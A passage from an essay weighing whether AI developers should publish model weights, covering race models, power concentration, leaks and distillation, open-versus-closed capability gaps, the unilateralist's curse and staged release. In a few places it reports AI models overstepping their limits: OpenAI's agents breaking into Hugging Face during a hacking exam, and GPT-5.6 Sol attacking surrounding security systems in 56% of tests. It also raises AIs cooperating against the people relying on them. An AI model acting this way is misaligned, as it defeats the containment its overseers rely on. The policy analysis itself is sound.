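| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Disaster is more likely here when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams without this knowledge have neither of these reasons to be reckless.

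Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions. When ability matters little and hostility is low, it can be safer for everyone to know every team's ability than for each team to know only its own. Extra teams can also help if each knows only its own ability and ability matters a lot. With µ equal to 5 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

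### What the model implies about publishing

Publishing would probably change several of the model's quantities. More teams could compete, so the number of teams, n, would rise. They would start from the same methods, so the spread in their abilities, µ, might shrink, although Armstrong and colleagues think the importance of ability depends mostly on the technology. In the model, lowering µ from 2 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% for two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities.

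But sharing technology may also build trust, and Armstrong and colleagues list it among the ways to reduce hostility between teams. Suppose that publishing raises the number of teams from two to five and halves their hostility. If everyone knows every team's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 42% to 45%, so the extra trust almost offsets the risk added by the extra teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, the chance rises from zero to 20%.

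The earlier formula for the danger of many holders treated each holder's chance of causing a disaster, q, as fixed. If the holders are racing, q may rise with their number, because each has more reason to hurry. Adding holders would then be more dangerous than the formula implies.

These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the first AI decides everything, so only the winner's precautions matter, and that every precaution slows a team down. Real customers, however, may prefer a reliable product to a dangerous one that arrives a month earlier. Full hostility is also extreme, since most people at an AI company would presumably rather lose to a rival than die. With no hostility, no team in the model cuts precautions.

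Other assumptions make the race look safer than it might be. One is that every team knows exactly how much danger each safety cut creates. A team that wrongly thinks its AI is harmless would cut more, and publication would give such teams a better chance of winning.

The result about knowledge is also limited because teams in the model use knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. Real governments and companies also need it to check whether others are keeping an agreement to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about announcing capabilities in an unregulated race, but a much weaker reason for caution about reporting them to inspectors.

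### One company or state in control

If Dr Good wins, everyone else has to trust him with a system more powerful than their own. Musk and Altman wanted OpenAI to distribute AI widely so that no single person or company would have that power. In February 2016 Musk was worried about Google's DeepMind laboratory, which he accused of having a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI soon had the same problem. It says that in 2017 Musk wanted a majority of its shares, initial control of its board and the post of chief executive, and that the others refused because they thought no individual should have absolute control. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, but the dispute still shows why a founding promise to share power may not determine who ends up with it.

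Alexander thought this danger was much smaller than extinction. Microsoft once dominated computing, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and governments can break up companies that become too powerful. If an AI could defeat the American military before the government noticed, that would imply a hard takeoff, in which publishing would be even more dangerous. He would prefer constitutional government to rule by Google, but he thought the difference was minor compared with the destruction of humanity.

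His reply relies on a government to restrain the company, so it is less convincing if the government controls the AI. It also does not address the possibility that one group could stay in power forever. Permanent tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

Suppose that publishing raises the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points but lowers the chance of permanent rule by one group by 10 points. On these invented figures, publishing is better if that rule would be more than a fifth as bad as extinction. A developer should therefore publish the system if they expect a cruel ruler and keep it secret if they expect a fairly benevolent one.

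Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't easily screen its users, so it took the models offline for everyone. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6. Interest in open models rose, since nobody can withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it.

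The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through developers' services. Its author works for Reflection, an open-weight developer. The Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open weights let countries avoid relying on a supplier that a foreign government can shut off overnight.

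Siegel (2026), in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, makes a related argument about knowledge, comparing a closed AI to a library whose owner decides which books people may read and quietly rewrites some of them. He wants companies to publish training code and data as well as weights, because users who have only the weights can run a model but can't see how it came to behave as it does. His argument doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or a would-be dictator, since doctors and judges could come to rely on systems that only a few companies understand.

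### What publishing can distribute

Publishing code spreads power only if code is what other people lack. Bostrom notes that once algorithms are public, computing power matters more, and people who are already rich or powerful can buy more of it. He thinks this might be better than control by whichever small company happens to make a breakthrough. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in August 2026. In his view, AI's need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power, and open models only partly change this because people still need computing power to train and run them.

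The outcome would be different if everyone had enough hardware and the last obstacle was an idea. Suppose that building an AI takes three key ideas, and that one researcher has a 10% chance of finding each during a given period. If nobody publishes, a lone researcher has a 0.1% chance of finding all three, while a group of ten that shares its work has a 28% chance. If the first two ideas are public, the lone researcher's chance rises to 10% and the group's to 65%. By this simplified version of Bostrom's reasoning, openness cuts the group of ten's advantage from almost 300 times to less than seven. Openness therefore makes a very small group more likely to win, and that group could then take control.

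Bostrom also distinguishes rule by a small group from what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the highest level. A singleton could be democratic. He expects openness to make both outcomes less likely, but he sees a drawback in reducing the chance of a singleton. If a future technology makes attack much easier than defence, a singleton might be able to prevent anyone from using it, whereas many independent powers might not.

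If the main concern is existential risk, he tentatively judges the political effects of openness to be negative. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to favour a close race. A future civilisation might be so rich that even a small share of its wealth would give someone almost everything they could want, so a secure small share could be better than a gamble on a large one.

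### Sharing benefits and keeping promises

Openness could also make developers less eager to win. Bostrom argues that if they expect to share fully in the benefits even when someone else builds AI first, they have less reason to put speed before safety. In the race model, this corresponds to less hostility between teams. For five teams that know only their own capabilities, halving hostility from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 44%.

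A project can share benefits without publishing its code. In March 2016 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that the laboratory might not immediately share a potentially dangerous technology but would give away all the benefits of its research. Bostrom suggests that developers could own shares in one another or form joint ventures, so that each would profit from a rival's success.

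Rivals still have to believe a project's promise to share advanced AI, and Bostrom points out that openness doesn't make the promise credible if the project can stop being open when the AI becomes valuable. OpenAI behaved much as he feared. Altman promised in public that everyone would have its work, and a few weeks later Sutskever and Musk agreed in private that it should become less open. Siegel makes the same complaint about today's open-weight developers, who publish models but don't promise to publish their most capable future ones, and he calls openness on these terms "a favor".

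Once a developer has published its weights, no later board can take them back, so rivals don't have to rely on a promise to share them. But a project that wants rivals to be certain they will get its final system must give up the option of withholding it, even if tests later show that it is unsafe. A binding agreement to share profits would let the project reassure rivals and keep that option, but a rival in another country might not trust the courts to enforce the agreement.

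*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards and the pace of development if both had leading open-weight models. Each would then be asking the other to accept limits that also applied to itself. If only China had such models, it might suspect that American safety proposals were meant to damage its industry.

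Hedlin concedes that open weights carry special risks. He hopes American researchers will develop safeguards that are harder to remove, then share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. His argument therefore best supports publishing safety methods. If better safeguards don't arrive in time, the two governments might agree on standards for future models while people keep running dangerous copies of the old ones.

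Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts that closed models give anyone the control their developers claim. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he says that a developer can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the dangerous people were never customers. He also reports Mozilla's estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but earn only 4% of the money, which gives closed companies a commercial reason to want restrictions. Mozilla has its own interest, since it has long supported open source and signed the July letter. He is right that one company can't withdraw other companies' published models, but it can still avoid publishing a model more dangerous than any of them.

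Amodei told critics in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that he prefers to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop companies from training on other models' answers to copy their abilities on an industrial scale, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Hindustan Times objects that these measures favour companies that already own the computing power. The objection to the restrictions on chips and copying is fair, but testing open and closed models alike need not favour either if small developers can afford the tests.

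### Would many holders check one another?

In 2015 Levy asked Altman whether OpenAI's work would help someone like Dr Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. Brockman later wrote that many about equally capable agents could keep any one bad actor in check. If they are right, each additional group that has the code adds less danger than it seems to, because it can also help defend against bad actors.

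A hacking case gives some support for this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026. But Hugging Face was cleaning up after the attack, so its success doesn't show that a defender with equal access would have prevented it.

Biology may be worse for defenders. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. Publishing gives both sides the model, and defenders could use it to understand the virus perfectly. But they would still need clinical trials and factories to test and produce a vaccine, and those are slower than an attack.

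Groups with access to the same weights can still have unequal power, because a group with 12,000 chips can run about a thousand times as many copies of a model as a group with 12. The weaker groups would have to combine against the stronger one, and they might not notice the danger in time. In a hard takeoff, the first group to launch could be far ahead before anyone else reacted.

Bostrom questions whether the AIs would be on our side. Competition among modern humans did little to help other human species. AIs might compete for human customers under a strong state that kept order, as companies do now. Without such a state, he suggests, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to ally with stronger states and hope those states would win.

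Copies of the same published system may share a flaw. Suppose that each of ten AIs has a 20% chance of failing to stop a dangerous one. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw disables them all, the chance that all ten fail is at least 5%. Forks with different training might avoid some shared flaws, but forks from the same weights would start with most of the same flaws.

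AIs can also cause trouble by interacting, even if none is faulty on its own. Bostrom's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when fairly simple trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. More capable AIs might also find ways to cooperate against the people relying on them to compete.

Openness would probably increase the number of developers, but it would also encourage them to use the same code, so it might not produce a more varied set of AIs. If several AIs could keep one another safe, Bostrom suggests that a single developer might be better placed to create them, because it could make sure they were equally capable. It would still have to make them different enough not to fail together, and everyone else would have to trust it.

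## How long a secret lasts

A team that withholds its system gains only the time until somebody else has an equivalent. An outsider may get the system through a leak or theft. Another developer may build something as good by hiring the team's former employees, imitating the model's answers, or working out the same methods alone. That developer may then publish the result. Some secrets in AI have lasted a week and others have lasted years.

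### Leaks and theft

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Seven days later, on 3 March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Presumably a single approved researcher was enough to end the secrecy, even if all the others kept to the rules. Meta sent takedown notices, but people kept passing the files directly to one another. No catastrophe followed, and that July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

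A company can also publish something by mistake. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, that included a file from which anyone could reconstruct about half a million lines of source code. Copies spread within hours. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the update. Competitors could see how Anthropic had built the assistant, but they couldn't run Claude themselves because the file didn't contain the model's weights.

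Theft can go unnoticed for much longer. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he began copying documents about Google's AI chips and data-centre software in May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages in about a year. Google did not question him until December 2023, nineteen months after he started. Any list of known thefts is therefore bound to be incomplete, and a team may believe its work is still secret after someone has stolen it.

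The public cases mostly concern documents and code, but weights are easy to copy once a thief has reached them. Copying a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 19 minutes. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a theft would take long enough for someone to notice.

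### Employees who leave

People who change jobs take what they have learned with them, even if they copy no files. Most leading American AI companies are in California, which does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

On 30 June 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named eleven recruits to a new laboratory, seven of them from OpenAI. The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives Muse Spark 155.1 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month earlier, 156.1. So Meta nearly matched OpenAI in a little over nine months. It also had enormous computing power and its own experienced staff, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from knowledge the recruits brought.

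### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also learn from a closed model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's answers without permission. By Anthropic's count, they held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for 150,000. The companies allegedly wanted Claude's skill at programming and at using other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use such grades to train its own model by trial and error.

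Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies bought access through resellers who replaced each banned account with a new one. It identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the records behind these findings, so outsiders can't check them. It also used the accusation to argue for restrictions on selling chips to China.

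TechInformed reported in February that none of the three companies had answered publicly or responded to requests for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November, says that several leading Chinese laboratories, which it doesn't name, reject the view that distillation accounts for their progress. They could still have used some distillation, because a company can copy a competitor's answers and also make advances of its own.

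It is uncertain how much ability one model can gain from another in this way. In March 2023 a Stanford team spent less than $600 training a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and people comparing the two models' answers liked them about equally. But two months later, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that such copies mainly picked up the original's style and improved little on tasks that the copied examples did not cover. MiniMax's alleged copying involved 13 million exchanges, 250 times the number of Stanford's examples, and concentrated on a few valuable skills, so it probably achieved more.

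Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign to imitate Claude while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A developer that sells access to a closed model should therefore expect imitation to start at once, even if the weights stay secret.

### Rediscovery and other people's releases

Another developer may find the method independently. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later and was the first really capable open reasoning model. Open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4.

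DeepSeek published its method, which relied heavily on rewarding the model for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on its models' answers, which DeepSeek denied. It is therefore unclear how much DeepSeek rediscovered independently, and the same doubt may apply to most cases in a field where developers can try each other's products. Even a developer that copied nothing knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which saved it from spending years on the wrong one.

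Finally, a competitor with an equally good model may publish it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports measurements on which it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Even if Anthropic's security had been perfect, the public would still have had weights of about that quality.

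Such releases may become rarer or slower. The research firm RedMonk found that developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Developers used to cite safety checks as the reason, but their reasons are increasingly commercial. Meta, which published its Llama models, kept Muse Spark closed.

### What better security can add

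These dangers add up. To use invented numbers, if leaks, theft and departing staff each have a 1% chance of ending a secret in any given month, imitation has a 5% chance, and rediscovery or publication by a competitor has a 12% chance, the combined chance is about 20% a month, and the secret lasts five months on average. If the team could eliminate the risks from leaks, theft and departing staff, the monthly chance would fall to 17% and the average would rise only to 5.9 months.

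If a team is so far ahead that imitation and rediscovery together have only a 1% chance of ending its secret each month, the secret lasts 25 months on average with the same security as before, and 100 months with perfect security. Security therefore prolongs secrecy most for a project with no close competitors.

Security also affects who gets the system, because far more people can use leaked weights than can use a rediscovered method. Having many rivals therefore doesn't justify careless security, even though security can't preserve a project's lead for long.

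### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has general data on how long AI secrets last. The nearest substitute is how long open-weight models take to match the scores of closed ones.

Epoch AI calculated how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model of any kind on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It defined the lag as the time since the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

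The estimated gap depends heavily on the meaning of "not significantly better". Each score on the index is uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If catching up instead requires a higher score, the gap grows to six months.

Epoch AI also gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving the public scores. Companies with closed models also sometimes hold back their best ones, which leaves those models out of the comparison. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

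AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured only hacking ability. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those requiring ten years' experience in security. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

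The institute therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It gave more weight to the short tasks because it had only a few simulated networks, and these had no defenders. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, which would make the gap look slightly too long. Epoch AI's index is biased in the opposite direction.

Later figures do not settle on one number:

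- In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on a hacking version of Epoch AI's index and found the gap in his title.
- In November Tom's Hardware said that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, could fall as much as nine months behind. Its reasons were tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. This is a forecast, and it depends on both restrictions working.
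- On 3 December Raschka put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on a general index. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give a range of three to twelve months, depending on the ability. Some of the disagreement is also about when to measure the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day it came out and 93 days behind a month later, because no better open model had appeared.

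AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws. But a fix doesn't protect users until they receive it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release.

### Why the gap is not the life of a secret

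A model's test scores don't reveal how its developer made it, so the secret can outlast the advantage it gave. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody has obtained its weights. But since open models caught up in 2024, keeping those weights secret has withheld very little from anyone. LLaMA's weights, by contrast, were public within a week of its release, when hardly anyone could have built an equivalent.

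The measured gap also starts on the day a closed model comes out. Its developer may have had it for months by then, as Raschka acknowledges, and competitors could not query it or copy its answers before its release. A project that never released its system in any form might keep its lead longer than the published gaps suggest.

An average over many tests is also a poor guide to any one dangerous ability. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic report that GLM-5.3 was building comparable attacks about five months later. An ability that depends on scarce data or very large amounts of computing power could take much longer to spread.

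The gap in months also doesn't show how far ahead the best model is at a given moment. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had already scored 60. If one company made a sudden leap, the gap in months would stay short for a while, however large the leap was.

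The time until another closed developer catches up is shorter, and it matters more to a team that fears a reckless competitor. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released models that Epoch AI places within 1.4 points of one another, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. None of the three could have counted on a lead long enough for months of extra safety work. Any one of them could also have ended the secrecy for all three by publishing its weights.

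### The most optimistic holder decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this sort of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several parties can each take an action that affects everybody. They all want what is best for the world, but each has its own imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on its estimate, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic party favours it, even if the others are right that it is a mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse.

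If five companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 41%, by the same formula as for the danger of many holders. With ten companies it is 65%. Here, though, an honest mistake is enough, without any malice or even carelessness.

The easiest remedy is for the five to decide together. If publication required three of them to agree, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41% to 0.9%.

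When the parties can't confer, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg think that each should be less willing to act than its own estimate suggests. If the errors follow a bell curve, a company that would wrongly approve a dangerous release 10% of the time must cut this to 2.1% to bring the risk that any of the five publishes it back down to 10%. It can do so by publishing only when the estimated benefit exceeds zero by at least three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of the typical error. Even with this caution, if the release would do as much good as the dangerous one would do harm, the chance that at least one of the five publishes is still 99.8%, because at least one of five independent judges is very likely to see a large benefit.

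A company that is alone in favour of release should also ask whether it has misjudged the danger. Suppose release is beforehand as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each of five companies independently judges correctly 90% of the time. If one favours release and four oppose it, the odds are 729 to 1 that release is dangerous.

These results assume that the companies make their mistakes independently. Companies that rely on the same safety tests will tend to be wrong together, which brings the chance of a wrong release closer to 10% but also makes their agreement less reassuring. Companies may also have commercial motives. If four competitors have kept their models private because they sell access to them, their decision is not evidence about safety. A fifth may need customers enough to publish a model it considers risky. Then the chance of publication could be well above 41%, and better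 judgement would not reduce it.

The unilateralist's curse does not justify giving everyone a veto. If any one of five parties can block a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a safe release for a dangerous one, they will block 41% of safe releases.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced this problem shortly before the Second World War. In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons, particles found in the atomic nucleus, could split uranium atoms. If each split released more neutrons, these could split more atoms in a chain reaction and perhaps power a bomb. On 2 February Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that they keep any evidence of these extra neutrons from the public.

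In March, groups in New York and Paris both found the extra neutrons. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to hold them. Joliot-Curie's group published in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris and asked British physicists to join a general agreement. Joliot-Curie replied that the idea was reasonable but came too late, since American newspapers already had news of related work. The Americans saw no point in continuing alone and let their papers appear in April.

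On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each split atom releases 3.5 new neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either is enough for a chain reaction. Within a week, two separate groups of German physicists had alerted their government to the possible uses of uranium. Joliot-Curie had not wanted to help Germany, but he believed in open science, wanted credit for his discovery, and doubted that the secret would keep. His decision to publish was enough to end the attempt at secrecy for everybody.

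The second attempt went better, because the war had begun and the physicists had an organisation. In 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission so that a committee could decide which to withhold. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper until 1946. It suggested that a new element, later named plutonium, could be made from ordinary uranium and might split as easily as the rare form of uranium. One important paper still got through on 15 June 1940, when Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson announced that they had made element 93, which turns into plutonium, and British scientists protested.

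The most valuable secret may have been that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, which needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi's group discovered this, and Szilard insisted on withholding the result, to Fermi's annoyance. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce.

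Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), and Richard Rhodes, in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), treat the graphite secret as important because Fermi's figures could have shown the Germans their mistake. Mark Walker, who studied the German records for *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), argues that German priorities did more than American silence to prevent a German bomb. The German army knew that purer graphite might work but thought it too expensive, and in 1942 officials decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war.

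The physicists also had an advantage that AI developers lack. Someone who read every withheld paper would still have needed years and huge factories to make the material for a bomb, but someone who has a model's weights can use the model the same day.

Early in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission and found that the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred from this that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

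## Options between full release and secrecy

A team can publish only part of its work, publish after a delay, let a few outsiders use the system, or change the system so that published weights are less useful to criminals. Ideally, outsiders would find faults without receiving anything they could alter or launch early. If only some outsiders take part, someone has to choose them.

| Option | What outsiders get | Who could make a corrupted copy |
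|---|---|---|
| Publish safety methods and goals | Papers, tests and plans | Nobody, from these alone |
| Open early, close later | The early systems | Anyone, but only of an early system |
| Staged or scheduled release | The whole system, after a delay | Anyone, once the delay ends |
| Vetted access | Use of the system through the developer's service | Nobody, unless the weights leak |
| Weights that resist alteration | Weights without some dangerous knowledge | Anyone willing to do more work |

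### Publishing safety methods and goals

Bostrom favours openness about safety techniques, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also expects openness about goals and governance to help projects whose aims many people share. He is less sure about announcing capabilities, because it could help governments and the public prepare better but might also make rivals hurry.

He also argues that outsiders may be especially useful for safety, because they are less likely to share the team's illusions about it. A team constantly gets objective feedback on what its system can do, but much less on whether the system is safe, so it can more easily fool itself about safety. If the team is unusually careful, outsiders may instead make the project less safe, because those who join could be less conscientious than the insiders.

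Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, proposed that a project could publish its objective function, which defines the system's goal, and withhold the optimisation code that pursues that goal. The public could then check the aims without being able to run the system. She thought it extremely unsafe to release all the code of an AGI before extensive debugging.

Her proposal requires a system whose aims are written down in one readable place, and today's models have no such place. A developer can publish a description of how its model should behave, but readers can't tell from the description whether the model follows it.

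OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) has the same limitation. It describes how OpenAI assessed and restrained its new model, GPT-6 Astra. One test used the hardest tasks from the hacking exam during which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and gave each model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Other developers can copy the idea of the test, and nobody can build a dangerous system from it. But outsiders couldn't repeat the test on Astra from the description, so they had to take OpenAI's word for the result.

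Publishing methods therefore improves safety work in general but does little to debug a particular system. It also helps only if other developers use the methods. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio et al., July 2026 edition), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Publishing more methods would not have helped in those cases.

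### Opening early and closing later

If dangerous AI is still a long way off, whatever a project publishes today would probably have spread anyway by the time it matters. Bostrom suggests that a project might therefore publish its code and science at first and stop as the critical stage approaches. For example, if rivals would take 18 months to find a method by themselves, publishing it five years before anyone can build a dangerous system gives them only a temporary gain, since they would have found it well before then. But if the project publishes it only six months before, rivals will have a method in the final stage that they would otherwise lack.

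The project has to know which of these situations it is in, but no clear signal marks the start of the critical stage. A team that recognizes it a year or two late may give away the discoveries it meant to keep. Closing too early would be safer, but the project would lose outside help sooner.

Bostrom himself objects that rivals can't rely on a promise to share advanced AI if the project can stop sharing whenever it likes. A strong custom of openness might make the promise more believable, but only by making it harder for the project to stop sharing when it should.

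Publishing the code early and withholding it later is also badly timed for debugging, because volunteers would examine the weak systems and then lose access just as faults became dangerous. Their tools and experience would still be useful, and the project could hire some of them. But the people still inside the project would have to find any faults that appear only in the final system. The last open version would also remain available, and any group with enough hardware could continue developing it.

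### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of the four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the company released the rest over nine months:

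- February: 124 million weights.
- May: 355 million weights, with samples of text from all four versions so that researchers could train programs to detect it.
- August: 774 million weights.
- November: the full model, with 1.5 billion weights.

Between stages of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI watched websites and forums where people organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no clear case of anyone doing so. The talk had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI thought press coverage of the first announcement had attracted them.

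Four research groups also studied the model, either under a legal agreement or through a secure connection to the larger versions. A group at Cornell examined how easily the model's text misled people and found diminishing returns from the larger versions. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Groups at the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on its biases and on detecting its output. OpenAI chose these partners after long negotiations.

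This was a sensible way to use the time, but it was a weak test. Each stage provided evidence about a smaller model than the next one, and the release was staged because larger models tend to be more capable. OpenAI could watch amateurs in public forums, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that it could not rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals. Society could also notice and survive the harms OpenAI feared. If one corrupted copy could cause an irreversible disaster, a developer could not learn much by publishing a weak version and watching what happened.

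OpenAI also lacked full control of the schedule. A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 from its description. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to other researchers, while the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that GPT-2 could be reproduced. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable for a model it had already described.

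A developer can also host the finished model first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues recommend experimenting with partial access because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its safeguards or decide not to publish. Unlike the first stages of GPT-2's release, this trial tests the same model that the developer means to publish. But the weights must stay secret in the meantime. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Research on a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

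### Publishing on a schedule

American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models. *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026 by the Manhattan Institute think tank, proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent evaluation of its risks.

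The proposal is mainly about competition with China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. The Manhattan Institute blames this partly on irregular American releases, since companies can't plan around a model that may have no successor. Regular releases would also let several hosting firms offer the same American model, and competition among them would lower its price.

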